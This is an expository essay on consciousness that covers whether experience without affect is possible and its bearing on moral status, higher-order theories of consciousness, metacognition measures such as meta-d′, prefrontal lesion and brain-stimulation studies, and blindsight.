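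Something can also be easy to imagine but impossible. Someone who knows no chemistry might imagine a glass of water that contains no hydrogen, but he is imagining some other clear liquid, because water contains hydrogen. If Solms is right that consciousness is affective by nature, a blob that experienced brightness without affect would be impossible in the same way.

Much of the debate about these creatures concerns morality, where real possibility matters less. Lee points out that when we ask what is valuable, we can consider anything that might be true for all we know. We can ask what would follow if lobsters were conscious, or if they weren't, even though one of these may be impossible. This is reasonable, but it means philosophers can use Vulcans and blobs to test moral views without having shown that such beings could exist.

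Someone who thinks zombies are impossible can still accept that Vulcans are possible. Zombies are usually defined as physically identical to humans but without experience. If experience is a physical process in the brain, a creature with exactly the same brain activity as a human must have it too, so zombies are impossible. But a Vulcan could have a different brain and would behave differently, for instance by not crying out when she burned her hand.

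Suppose you and a Vulcan, who never feels pleasure or displeasure, both glance at a grey wall, and the glance feels neutral to you. If it feels the same to her, you differ only in what you would feel in other situations. It is hard to see why your experience of the wall now should depend on whether you could suffer tomorrow. Solms offers a reason why it would, but his evidence does not separate feeling from arousal. So experience without pleasure or displeasure is probably possible, though someone who thinks even your neutral glance contains a faint feeling would reject the comparison.

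### What this means for moral status

If Vulcans, conscious beings that feel no pleasure or displeasure, are impossible, then every conscious being can feel good or bad. In that case, the view that moral status depends on consciousness and the view that it depends on affect agree about every conscious being. If Vulcans are possible, the two views disagree about them. Chalmers thinks this disagreement is unlikely to matter for animals, because affect seems to be one of the oldest kinds of experience. He thinks it may matter for AI systems, because researchers have clearer ideas about how to build perception and thought than how to build affect.

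Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He also asks us to consider humans whose feelings are barely above zero. If they matter as much as other people, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling would make such a difference. If they matter much less, then real people with muted feelings also matter much less, which he finds unacceptable. Smithies could answer that someone who loses the last trace of feeling goes from caring a little to not caring at all.

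Smithies thinks it might be wrong to destroy a Vulcan for the same reason it is wrong to destroy a rainforest, which is that others value it. He holds that a being can be better or worse off only if it has desires, and that desires require a disposition to feel attracted or averse to things. He leaves open whether all such feelings are forms of pleasure or displeasure. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad even if it affected nobody else. But his intuition may be unreliable, because it is hard to imagine a scientist with a lifelong project without also imagining that she would be sad to lose it. Chalmers is much less sure about the blob, and is only somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status.

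In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) holds that consciousness alone makes a being the kind of thing that can be better or worse off, even if its welfare must always be zero. Luke Roelofs takes the middle position that a being has moral status if it is motivated by conscious states, either feelings or judgements of value. That would include Vulcans but not the brightness blob.

Shepherd asks why the motivation has to be conscious. If Vulcans matter because they know what is valuable and make plans to pursue it, zombies seem able to do the same. He is therefore tempted to conclude that a being could have moral status without any experience.

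## The argument that a state is conscious only if one is aware of it

A Vulcan who felt neither good nor bad would presumably still be aware that she was looking at a grey wall. Higher-order theorists think this awareness, rather than any feeling, makes her perception of the wall conscious.

The argument begins with mental states that are not conscious. D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes, cannot tell whether a slot is upright or horizontal, but she can post a letter through it almost as well as anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that her brain apparently has a separate, intact visual system for guiding movement, which registers the angle of the slot without her being aware of it. The philosopher David Armstrong gave the example of a driver who has been daydreaming and suddenly realises that he noticed nothing of the last few miles. He must have seen the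 road, or he would have crashed.

### Rosenthal's argument

The philosopher David Rosenthal has defended the best-known higher-order theory since 1986. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The same kind of mental state, such as seeing a road, can be conscious or unconscious.
2. A state that you are in no way aware of being in is not conscious.
3. So if a state is conscious, you are in some way aware of being in it.
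4. This awareness is what makes the state conscious.

Philosophers call the third claim the transitivity principle. In his encyclopedia article *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2026), Rosenthal treats it as common sense, a way of saying which states we mean before we have a theory of them. A theory then has to explain what the awareness consists in.

If the awareness of a state also had to be conscious, it would need a further awareness of it, and so on forever. Rosenthal avoids this regress by holding that the awareness is usually unconscious. When you look at a red cup, you consciously see red and are unconsciously aware that you see it. You become conscious of that awareness only when you introspect, which takes another mental state.

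The transitivity principle follows logically from the second claim, so a first-order theorist who rejects the principle must also reject that claim. Fred Dretske did so using an example in which you carefully examine two pictures that are identical except for an extra spot in one, and you notice no difference. Dretske thinks you consciously saw the extra spot but were not aware of seeing it. Rosenthal and others reply that you may well have been aware of seeing the spot without being aware that it was the difference between the pictures. This reply seems right, since the only thing you clearly failed to notice was how the pictures differed.

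A better reason to doubt the second claim is that "conscious" has two meanings. In everyday speech, an unconscious desire is one its owner doesn't know about, and in that sense the claim is obvious. In the other sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and the question is whether that can be true of a state you are unaware of. Ned Block calls a higher-order theory "modest" if it explains consciousness only in the everyday sense and "ambitious" if it explains experience. The appeal to common sense supports the modest theory, but the ambitious one needs a further argument.

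Higher-order theorists often reply that an experience we are unaware of makes no sense. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, writes that he doesn't consciously perceive an apple if he is totally unaware of perceiving it. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, find it hard to imagine what such an experience would be like. But anyone who imagines an experience is thinking about it, so such experiences would be hard to imagine even if they were common.

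First-order theorists still have to explain why D.F. doesn't consciously see the angle of the slot. They could say that a perception is conscious if it can influence what a person believes and thinks, and unconscious if it only guides the person's hand. That would distinguish conscious from unconscious perceptions without mentioning awareness of them.

### How much awareness is required

Rosenthal's version is among the most demanding. To consciously see a red cup, you must have a thought at that moment to the effect that you are seeing red. The thought must also seem direct. If your psychiatrist persuades you that you want to kill your boss, you become aware of the desire, but it may still not feel like anything.

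From the top of a tower block you can see trees, roads, cars and pedestrians all at once, and it seems implausible that you have a separate thought about seeing each of them. Higher-order theorists have replied that we experience much less of the scene than we think. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, by Brown, Lau and LeDoux, mentions another reply, that the thoughts may be comparative, such as "this is bluer than that", so fewer would be needed.

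Rosenthal denies that this awareness is metacognition, by which he means monitoring and assessing what one knows. You can be aware of seeing a cup without assessing how well you see it. Assessment can also happen without awareness. When you give up on a problem and the solution comes to you an hour later, something in your mind must have been checking possible answers. This shows that his higher-order thoughts are not judgements of confidence. But the thought that you are seeing red is still a judgement about your own mental state, so his theory does make metacognition, in this broader sense, a condition of experience.

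Peter Carruthers used to hold that you need only be disposed to have such a thought. This solves the problem of the crowded view, because you can be disposed to think about seeing each pedestrian without having the thought. Rosenthal objects that a disposition doesn't make you aware of anything. Defenders answer that you can know something you have never thought about, such as that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. That is a good example of knowledge, but it is less clear that unused knowledge could make a perception feel like something.

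Carruthers's explanation was that what a mental state represents depends partly on what the rest of the mind can do with it. Engineers have built devices for blind people that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on the back or tongue. At first the users feel only tickling. After they have controlled the camera themselves for a while, they perceive objects moving in space, although the touches are the same kind as before. Carruthers thought that, similarly, once a mind can think about experiences, its perception of green also represents that it is experiencing green. This version requires the capacity for metacognition, and apparently for mindreading, but not the constant use of either. Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories and now defends a first-order one.

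Rosenthal holds that your thought about your perception of red makes that perception conscious. Richard Brown instead identifies the conscious experience with the higher-order state itself, which represents the perception and determines what the experience is like. He and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux apply this version of the theory to emotion. This version requires concepts, but it is unclear whether it requires complex thoughts.

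Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory requires much less. Activity in the visual parts of the brain can come from the world, from imagination or from random noise, so the brain needs a way to tell these apart. Lau proposes that an automatic mechanism tags some signals as a reliable guide to the world at that moment, and that a perception is conscious when it has such a tag. The tag doesn't repeat what the perception represents, so the experience depends on both the sensory signal and the tag. The theory also has to allow for mental images, which people experience without taking them to be real.

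Brown and colleagues count the automatic recognition that an image comes from one's own imagination as an implicit kind of metacognition, but this recognition differs from confidence. People sometimes mistake something they imagined for something they saw. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming examined whether people have any insight into these mistakes, and found that people's confidence did not reveal whether they had imagined something or seen it.

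Most higher-order theorists deny that consciousness is the same as metacognition or confidence, yet many of their experiments ask people how sure they are. Brown and colleagues explain that consciousness and metacognition seem to share mechanisms in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They suggest that metacognition may have evolved first and that consciousness later used the same mechanisms. If so, some animals could have metacognition without being conscious.

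### Fear as awareness of oneself in danger

LeDoux and Brown apply this approach to emotion. They use "fear" only for the conscious feeling of being in danger. On their account, circuits below the cortex, including the amygdala, detect a threat and make you freeze or sweat without any experience. You feel afraid when a network in the cortex combines these signals with others and interprets the situation as dangerous to you. The same network makes you conscious of a red cup, and fear differs only in the information the network receives and in the role of the self.

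This reverses Solms's proposed order, in which seeing depends on feeling. LeDoux and Brown think both depend on higher-order representation. They regard Panksepp as a first-order theorist of emotion because he held that activity in the subcortical circuits is enough for a feeling.

LeDoux and Brown point out that how afraid people feel doesn't reliably predict how their bodies react. When people are shown threatening pictures that they say they cannot see, their amygdala still activates and their bodies respond, but they don't report fear, even when researchers ask them to examine how they feel. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats without abolishing the experience of fear, as S.M.'s panic after breathing carbon dioxide also suggests.

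This evidence makes it unlikely that activity in the amygdala is itself the feeling of fear. It is weaker evidence against Solms, who locates feeling in the brainstem and would also expect S.M. to be capable of panic. It also doesn't show that fear must be a higher-order state, since a first-order theorist could say that fear is a cortical state that represents danger in the world.

The account is also more plausible for fear, which involves a thought about oneself, than for a newborn's discomfort, which doesn't seem to. Similarly, Block thinks it would be remarkable if the mere thought that one is in pain had everything that makes pain awful.

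### Infants and animals

Higher-order theorists usually respond to the worry that their theory excludes infants and animals by saying that critics exaggerate what it requires. According to Brown and colleagues, some of them think that the necessary concepts are innate, others that they are simple, and others that no concepts are needed. In some versions of the theory, the monitoring happens automatically rather than being something the person does.

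Brown and colleagues leave open which animals are conscious. They suggest that perhaps only humans are aware of themselves as the owners of their experiences, but that other primates may have a simpler higher-order awareness of what they perceive or remember. Still other animals, they add, may have primitive forms of awareness, such as awareness of the state of their bodies, that involve no higher-order representation. To maintain that all experience requires higher-order representation, they would have to say that this primitive awareness doesn't feel like anything.

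Making the requirement lighter also weakens the argument for it. It sounds obvious that a state is not conscious if you are wholly unaware of it, but much less obvious that it is not conscious if no automatic mechanism has tagged it as reliable. Your body monitors your blood pressure without making you aware of it, and the tag may likewise not make *you* aware of anything. The confidence signals in Goupil and Kouider's infants might satisfy a very light requirement, but Rosenthal's argument gives such a requirement little support.

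A further problem is that scientists have developed these theories by studying adult humans. *HOTT and heavy*, an article on higher-order thought theory and animals, discusses checking whether an animal has the structures or abilities that such a theory treats as sufficient for consciousness. Jonathan Birch thinks theories based on humans are generally a poor tool for this. An animal that has the right abilities may well be conscious, but if it lacks them, it could be conscious in some other way.

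### Awareness of a state that does not exist

On Rosenthal's theory, the thought that you are seeing red is a higher-order state, distinct from seeing red, so one could presumably occur without the other. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, illustrate the difficulty this raises with a case where your visual system registers red but you are aware of yourself as seeing blue. The higher-order state seems irrelevant if you experience red, and the perception seems irrelevant if you experience blue. Block asks what is conscious when the higher-order state occurs with no perception at all, since a state that doesn't exist can't be conscious.

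Rosenthal thinks your experience would follow the higher-order state, because consciousness is a matter of how your mental life appears to you. His example is a dental patient who is in pain during drilling although the relevant nerve is dead. Fear and the vibration of the drill make the patient think something hurts, and once the dentist explains this, the patient is aware of only the noise and vibration. But fear may have caused an ordinary pain, just as expecting relief can reduce one.

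Lau and Brown argue that real cases of this kind count against first-order theories instead. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations, for example of faces, while knowing that they are not real. In a rare form of the syndrome, patients have damage to the primary visual cortex. Block favours Lamme's view that conscious sight depends on signals looping back to that area. If that view is right, these patients seem to have visual experiences without the first-order activity that should produce them. Block could give up this claim and say that other visual areas produce the hallucinations, and his theory would still be first-order.

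They also cite an experiment by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues, who showed people striped patterns in places they were attending to and in places they weren't. The patterns in the unattended places had stronger contrast, so people were equally good at detecting both. Yet people reported a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not there was one. Lau and Brown suggest that experience there was richer than the sensory signal could explain. But people may just have been readier to say yes. Brown and colleagues answer that the effect survived extensive training with feedback, which should have corrected a mere strategy. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some habits of answering are hard to unlearn.

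Even if Block's objection succeeds, it shows only that higher-order awareness is not enough for experience. Experience might still require both that awareness and a perception for it to be about. Some higher-order theorists, including Rocco Gennaro, accept that both are required and say that a thought about a perception that does not exist produces no conscious state.

### Whether awareness makes a state conscious

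Alvin Goldman objected in 1993 that being aware of a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so higher-order theorists need to explain why being aware of a perception should make the perception conscious. They can answer that we are aware of our own mental states in a special way and that rocks are the wrong kind of thing to become conscious. But they still have to explain what the awareness adds.

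*The Conscious Theory of Higher-Orderness* accepts that we are aware of all our conscious states but reverses Rosenthal's explanation. Suppose you sit on a park bench and feel that it is wet. Rosenthal says this feeling is conscious because you are aware of it, but you could equally be aware of it because it is conscious. Both explanations fit the fact that consciousness and awareness go together, so that fact cannot support one over the other. A first-order theorist could therefore accept the transitivity principle and reject only the last step of Rosenthal's argument.

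Introspection can't settle the matter either. Whenever you examine your experiences, you find only ones you are aware of, and that would be so even if you had others you weren't aware of.

If the reversed explanation is right, awareness would accompany every experience without being what makes it conscious. If that connection could never fail, a being that couldn't be aware of its own states would still lack experience. But if conscious states merely cause the awareness, an animal or infant might have conscious states without being aware of them. *The Conscious Theory of Higher-Orderness* leaves open whether the connection is causal or something stricter.

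### A less clear division between theories

Global workspace theory is usually classed as a first-order theory, because it doesn't require people to be aware of their own mental states. Shea and Frith, in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, argue that a workspace functions well only if each content comes with an estimate of how reliable it is. Suppose you are about to buy your nephew a chocolate bar and remember that he is allergic to nuts. You aren't sure the bar is free of nuts, but you are very sure you would regret making him ill, so you put it back. Your mind has to combine sight, memory and expected feeling to decide this, and confidence provides a common measure for weighing them.

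Shea and Frith cite evidence that such estimates arise without anyone asking for them. About a tenth of a second after a person makes a mistake, the brain produces an error signal, provided the person consciously perceived the stimulus. Judgements of confidence become less accurate when people have to rearrange unrelated items in memory, but not when they only remember them. This suggests that confidence relies on the same system as conscious reasoning.

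But Shea and Frith concede that a system could reason and make decisions without tracking reliability, though less well. They also use "conscious" to mean globally available, and they accept that some unconscious states carry estimates of confidence. So their argument gives us reason to expect metacognition in a well-designed workspace, but not to think that every being with experiences must have it.

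In *Theories of consciousness*, a talk to a seminar in Tokyo, Birch combines their argument with Lau's theory. A leading first-order theory now seems to need metacognition, while a theory from the higher-order family requires only a tag, so Birch thinks the distinction between the two families is no longer very useful. He also doubts the usual assumption that more animals are conscious if a first-order theory is true than if a higher-order theory is, because reality monitoring might be more widespread among animals than global broadcasting. *Learning to be conscious* (2019) also suggests ways to reconcile workspace and higher-order theories.

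The two theories are still not quite the same, though. Content in the workspace can have a low confidence rating, as when you see a figure in thick fog and can't tell who it is. You still consciously see something, so Lau's tag can't simply be a high confidence rating. Rosenthal requires a thought that one is in a certain mental state, and neither a tag nor a rating has to include that thought.

In *Reply to Commentators*, Gottlieb (2020) recalls arguing that the dispute between first-order and higher-order theorists was merely verbal, and says he began to doubt this soon after publishing the argument. He was probably right to doubt it, because Rosenthal and Dretske could agree about everything a fish can perceive and do, and that it has no awareness of its own mental states, but still disagree about whether a hook hurts it.

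## Measuring self-monitoring apart from perception

People can monitor their own vision and say how sure they are of what they saw. If someone could no longer monitor her vision at all but still had visual experiences, that would be strong evidence that such experiences do not require metacognition. To look for someone like this, researchers have to measure how well people monitor their vision separately from how well they see.

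### Sensitivity, criterion and insight

Suppose a faint light appears on half the trials of an experiment, and on each trial a participant says whether she saw it. Her hit rate, H, is how often she says yes when the light is there. Her false-alarm rate, F, is how often she says yes when it isn't. The hit rate alone doesn't measure how well she detects the light, because someone who always said yes would score 100 per cent.

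Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces some internal signal, which varies at random but is stronger on average when the light is there. The participant says yes when the signal passes a cut-off. Two numbers then describe her answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well she distinguishes light from no light, and the criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before saying yes. With 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms, her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. A more cautious person with 50 per cent hits and 2.3 per cent false alarms also has a d′ of 2, but her c is 1, which means that she detects the light equally well and denies seeing it much more often.

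To measure metacognition, experimenters also ask participants how confident they are after each answer. A person with good insight is usually confident when she is right and doubtful when she is wrong. But this match depends on how well she sees and how readily she calls herself confident, so researchers often use a measure called meta-d′, which compares her with an ideal observer whose confidence uses all the information behind each answer. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity this observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as hers does.

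If her d′ is 1.5 and her meta-d′ is 0.9, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.6. Her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with 60 per cent of her sensitivity. Some researchers instead subtract d′ from meta-d′, which gives −0.6.

The ratio is meant to leave out a person's overall confidence. Two people can both score 0.6 even if one is nearly always sure and the other nearly always doubtful. The separation isn't perfect in practice, and *Intention offloading* (2024) found that the ratio was related to people's average confidence. The ratio also doesn't measure experience. Someone could vividly see two groups of dots and have no idea whether she had picked the larger one.

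### Patients with frontal damage

In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex in surgery for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were 11 patients who had had temporal lobe surgery and 19 healthy people. On each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer adjusted the difference in the number of dots to keep everyone at about the same accuracy. In a second task, participants studied lists of 50 words, then chose which of two words had been on the list and rated their confidence.

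| | Prefrontal patients | Temporal patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence about dots | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Meta-d′/d′ for dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Meta-d′/d′ for words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were as accurate as everyone else, and about as confident, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Their score on this measure, 0.46, is uncertain because there were only seven patients, but its 95 per cent interval, 0.28 to 0.64, does not overlap with the healthy group's, 0.75 to 1.02. Their insight into their memory was normal, so the damage appears to have impaired only one kind of metacognition, although that insight may have recovered since surgery, or memory may be easier to monitor.

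The patients apparently still saw the dots, since they did as well as healthy people at almost the same level of difficulty. So visual experience does not require normal insight into one's vision. The result leaves open whether it requires any insight, because a ratio of 0.46 is well above zero. Fleming and his co-authors also did not ask how clear the dots looked, and they think clarity and confidence can probably vary independently.

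### Magnetic stimulation and a disputed replication

A brain may reorganise in the months after an operation, but it has much less time to do so after brief magnetic stimulation. Experimenters hold a coil against the head, and its magnetic pulses disturb the cortex beneath. In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness*, Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues (2010) stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the upper sides of the frontal lobes, for 20 seconds on each side. Their 20 participants briefly saw a square and a diamond, said which was on the left, and rated the shapes as clear or unclear compared with other trials. The computer kept accuracy near 75 per cent. Real stimulation lowered meta-d′ − d′ by about 0.4 compared with sham stimulation.

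Some higher-order theorists cite this as evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps make perceptions conscious. However, participants also called fewer shapes clear after the sham stimulation. A "clear" rating became a worse guide to whether the answer was correct only after the real stimulation.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to repeat the result with 90 people in five groups, asking about confidence instead of clarity. Prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch, which would let participants tell it from a sham, so they stimulated the top of the head in the control group instead. They excluded 37 people, mostly because their hit or false-alarm rates were below 5 or above 95 per cent. At such extremes z changes steeply, which makes estimates of meta-d′ unreliable.

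That left 12 people in the prefrontal group and 12 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the prefrontal group's meta-d′ − d′ rose by 0.06, a negligible difference in the opposite direction to the effect Rounis's group reported (Cohen's d of 0.09). In a second experiment, 17 of 27 recruits gave usable data, and prefrontal stimulation raised their score by 0.07 on average. Together, the results were about three times as likely if stimulation did nothing as if it had the kind of effect Rounis's group reported.

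When Bor and colleagues put the participants with extreme rates back in, the prefrontal group did significantly worse than the control group, but mainly because the control group had improved. The rule they had used to exclude those participants would also have excluded 13 of the 20 participants in the original study.

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation to prefrontal cortex*, defended the original finding, which Maniscalco had helped to produce. They simulated thousands of participants and found that excluding people with extreme rates did not reduce false positives. Bor's first experiment had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the original size. In the simulations, an effect appeared when everyone was included and vanished after the exclusions in 8.9 per cent of experiments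 with a real effect and 2.9 per cent of those without one. If the effect was equally likely to be real or not beforehand, the probability that it is real given this pattern is 0.089/(0.089 + 0.029), or about 75 per cent.

They are right that the first experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But the 75 per cent figure is based only on whether each result was statistically significant. It leaves out the second experiment and the size of the estimated effect after exclusions, which was almost zero. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor and his co-authors add that they never denied that the prefrontal cortex has a role in metacognition.

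Later attempts have also given mixed results. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, used brain scans to position the coil for each of 28 people. After prefrontal stimulation, people's ratings of how clearly they had seen a face were a worse guide to whether they had correctly called it upright or upside down (d of about 0.4). Adjusting for task performance weakened the effect, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.094). Their accuracy and average clarity ratings did not reliably change, nor did their insight into whether a face was happy or fearful. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, found no effect on the original task but found one with illusory figures, whose edges the viewer's brain fills in.

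*The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026), a review, says that disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive accuracy but not performance. This is probably true in some conditions, but failed replications make it less certain than the review suggests.

Other recent experiments changed how confident people were. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias but not mentalising*, used a weak electric current to make people less confident without changing their accuracy or speed. Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, found that a current over the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes made people more confident but made their confidence less informative. *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal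 Alpha-Band Modulation* (2026) reports a study of 88 people in which magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex weakened the effect of expectations on confidence but left meta-d′ unchanged. How sure people feel can therefore change while how well they monitor themselves stays the same. A theorist who thinks experience depends on monitoring has to say which of the two matters, if either.

### What prefrontal damage should do to experience

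If the prefrontal cortex produces the higher-order states that make perceptions conscious, damaging it should remove some experiences. Kozuch (2021), in *Underwhelming force*, describes what this loss would be like. At any moment you see colours, shapes and distances at many points. According to higher-order theory, you consciously see each of these only if a higher-order state, or part of one, represents your perception of it. An injury that removed a tenth of those states would therefore remove a tenth of your visual experience. You might have a blind patch in one place and lose colour in another, as MS did. The gaps would probably move, because prefrontal cells contribute to different representations at different times.

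The studies that higher-order theorists cite report nothing like this. In one, Del Cul and colleagues briefly showed people a symbol and then covered it with others. Patients with prefrontal damage needed about 20 milliseconds more between the first symbol and the others than healthy people did to report seeing the first. Even if the patients didn't experience a symbol they failed to report, they lost only its shape and identity and still saw the rest of the screen. In the experiment by Rounis's group, participants who missed the square and diamond would still have seen the stars that covered them. The patients who were bad at judging their answers about dots don't seem to have lost any visual experience.

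Kozuch concludes that these studies do not support higher-order theory, but he doesn't claim that they refute it, because the injuries may have missed the crucial area. The prefrontal cortex may also be unusually good at compensating for damage, since many of its cells contribute to each representation and undamaged ones might take over. He doubts this, because prefrontal injuries often cause lasting problems, including the poor insight of Fleming's patients. It would be surprising if an injury that can halve someone's insight into her vision left intact every state that makes her vision conscious.

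It would be less surprising if insight and consciousness depended on different processes. Rosenthal and Lau both distinguish the higher-order states in their theories from confidence. Morales and Lau expect the difference between conscious and unconscious perception to be subtle and specialised, because the two kinds of perception use much of the same brain tissue. A mechanism that only tags sensory signals as reliable need not copy them, so it might need few cells. If a single tag covered the whole scene, partial damage might not cause gaps.

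These replies are reasonable, but if the representation that experience requires is separate from confidence, then studies in which damage or stimulation made confidence less accurate are not evidence for higher-order theory either.

Patients might also have gaps in their experience without noticing them, especially if the injury impaired their introspection. MS, for example, never complained that the world had lost its colour. Kozuch thinks that a patient with some introspection left would notice such dramatic changes. That seems likely for large, shifting gaps, but less likely for small ones.

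### Confidence about things people say they did not see

Monitoring can apparently also occur without reported experience. In 2013 Lucie Charles and colleagues asked people to respond to a briefly flashed digit. People often said they had not seen the digit, but even then they could tell better than chance when their response was wrong. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (2026) describes a patient who reported seeing nothing in half of his visual field but bet as much money on his answers for that half as on his answers for the other.

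According to *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* (2020), studies of metacognition show that people can be aware of a mental state that is not conscious. This would contradict the transitivity principle, which holds that a state is conscious if and only if you are aware of being in it. Every higher-order theory relies on that principle, so all of them would be false. Applied to Charles's participants, the argument would be that they were aware of their perception of the digit, since they could tell when it had misled them, but did not consciously see the digit.

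They may not have been aware of their perception, though. Someone who hesitates before pressing a key could guess from the hesitation that she was wrong. For Rosenthal, awareness that seems to rest on a clue like this does not make a perception conscious, just as being persuaded by a psychiatrist that you have a desire does not make the desire conscious.

They may also have seen the digit faintly and had a strict criterion for saying so. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) studied people who had not expected an extra object to appear and said they had noticed nothing unusual. As a group, they could still say better than chance whether it had been on the left or the right, even if they were confident they had noticed nothing. They may have been partly aware of the object and reluctant to report it. But unconscious perception could produce the same result, so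 the experiment does not show that "unseen" objects are usually seen a little.

Like Block's objection, the argument would show at most that monitoring is not enough for experience, not that experience can occur without it.

Blindsight is the nearest thing to a complete loss of visual monitoring, but it does not show whether losing monitoring removes experience. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023) describes people with blindsight as having fairly good d′ and very low meta-d′. They have lost both their insight and their reported experience, as a higher-order theorist would expect. But their injury is in the visual cortex, and it may have removed the experience first, leaving them little to base their confidence on.

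### Dreams, absorption and minds that cannot report

Dreams are a more promising example of experience without much reflection. You might dream that you are late for an exam in a subject you have never studied, and feel terrible without wondering why you are taking it. Kozuch mentions an argument from dreams against higher-order theory by the philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is less active during dreaming sleep, so if higher-order states came from there, it would be hard to explain why dreams are experiences. A higher-order theorist can reply that this area may still produce the states when it is less active, or that another area produces them.

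Absorption is similar. Someone engrossed in a novel isn't thinking about looking at a page or about how well she sees it. But if the print on one line were smudged, she would probably slow down or tilt the book towards the light. Her brain may have been checking the quality of her vision all along.

Rosenthal can accept the examples of dreams and absorbed reading, because the higher-order thoughts in his theory are usually unconscious, and a dreamer or reader could have them without noticing. Lau's theory also fits the fact that dreamers believe what they see, if the automatic mechanism wrongly tags the images as real and the reflective judgement that would normally correct it is missing. So dreams and absorption are good evidence against the view that experience requires deliberate reflection, but not against the view that it requires an automatic signal.

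There is a similar gap in infants and animals. The 18-month-olds who searched longer after pointing to the right box apparently had a confidence signal well before they could describe their own minds. Some researchers let monkeys bet on their answers, since an animal that can tell whether it knows the answer should bet more when it is right. In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex But Not Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found that monkeys' monitoring of their memory depends on the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Confidence signals also occur outside the frontal lobes. Komura and colleagues found that cells in the monkey pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, respond in line with the animal's confidence about what it has seen. If humans have similar cells, a patient with severe frontal damage could lose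 much of her insight and still have an automatic confidence signal.

The best evidence that experience can occur without self-monitoring would come from an adult who could describe what she saw, but whose confidence was unrelated to whether she was right and whose brain showed no sign of registering her mistakes. None of the patients and volunteers in these experiments comes close to that. An animal that failed a betting test would not settle the question, because it might not have understood the bet, and a higher-order theorist could doubt that it was conscious. Reflective judgement about one's own mind is therefore probably not necessary for experience, but some automatic monitoring might be.

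## Blindsight and what it shows about awareness

Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can correctly answer questions about things they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. If they have no visual experience of these things, then perceiving something is not enough for experiencing it. Higher-order theorists think experience also requires awareness of one's own perception. But the main evidence that these patients lack visual experience is their own reports, and some researchers think the patients see faintly but are reluctant to call it seeing.

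### Good guesses in a blind field

Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Each half of it serves the opposite side of the visual field. G.Y., the most thoroughly studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of the left half in a traffic accident when he was eight. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reports that G.Y. used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. D.B., the first patient of the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, had damage to the right half and said he saw nothing on the left side of his visual field.

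In 1974 Weiskrantz and his colleagues reported that when they asked D.B. to guess anyway, he distinguished an X from an O, and lines at different angles, much more often than chance would predict. G.Y. can guess the direction of a moving object almost without error in some conditions. In a 1997 experiment, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc during one of two short intervals, and G.Y. had to say which. When he knew where to expect the disc, he was right on 98 per cent of trials at one location and 97 per cent at another, but he reported being aware of it on only 65 and 62 per cent.

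In blindsight, visual information probably reaches other visual areas by routes that bypass the primary visual cortex. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) cites scans of 17 patients with damage to that cortex. All those with blindsight had an intact connection from a relay station in the thalamus to an area that processes motion.

Weiskrantz distinguished two types of blindsight. In type 1, the patient guesses well but reports no awareness. In type 2, the patient feels that something happened but denies seeing it. One patient can show both types. G.Y., for example, is more likely to report a feeling when an object moves fast and stands out from its background than when it is faint and still. Type 1 matters more for theories of consciousness, because a patient with type 2 plainly experiences something.

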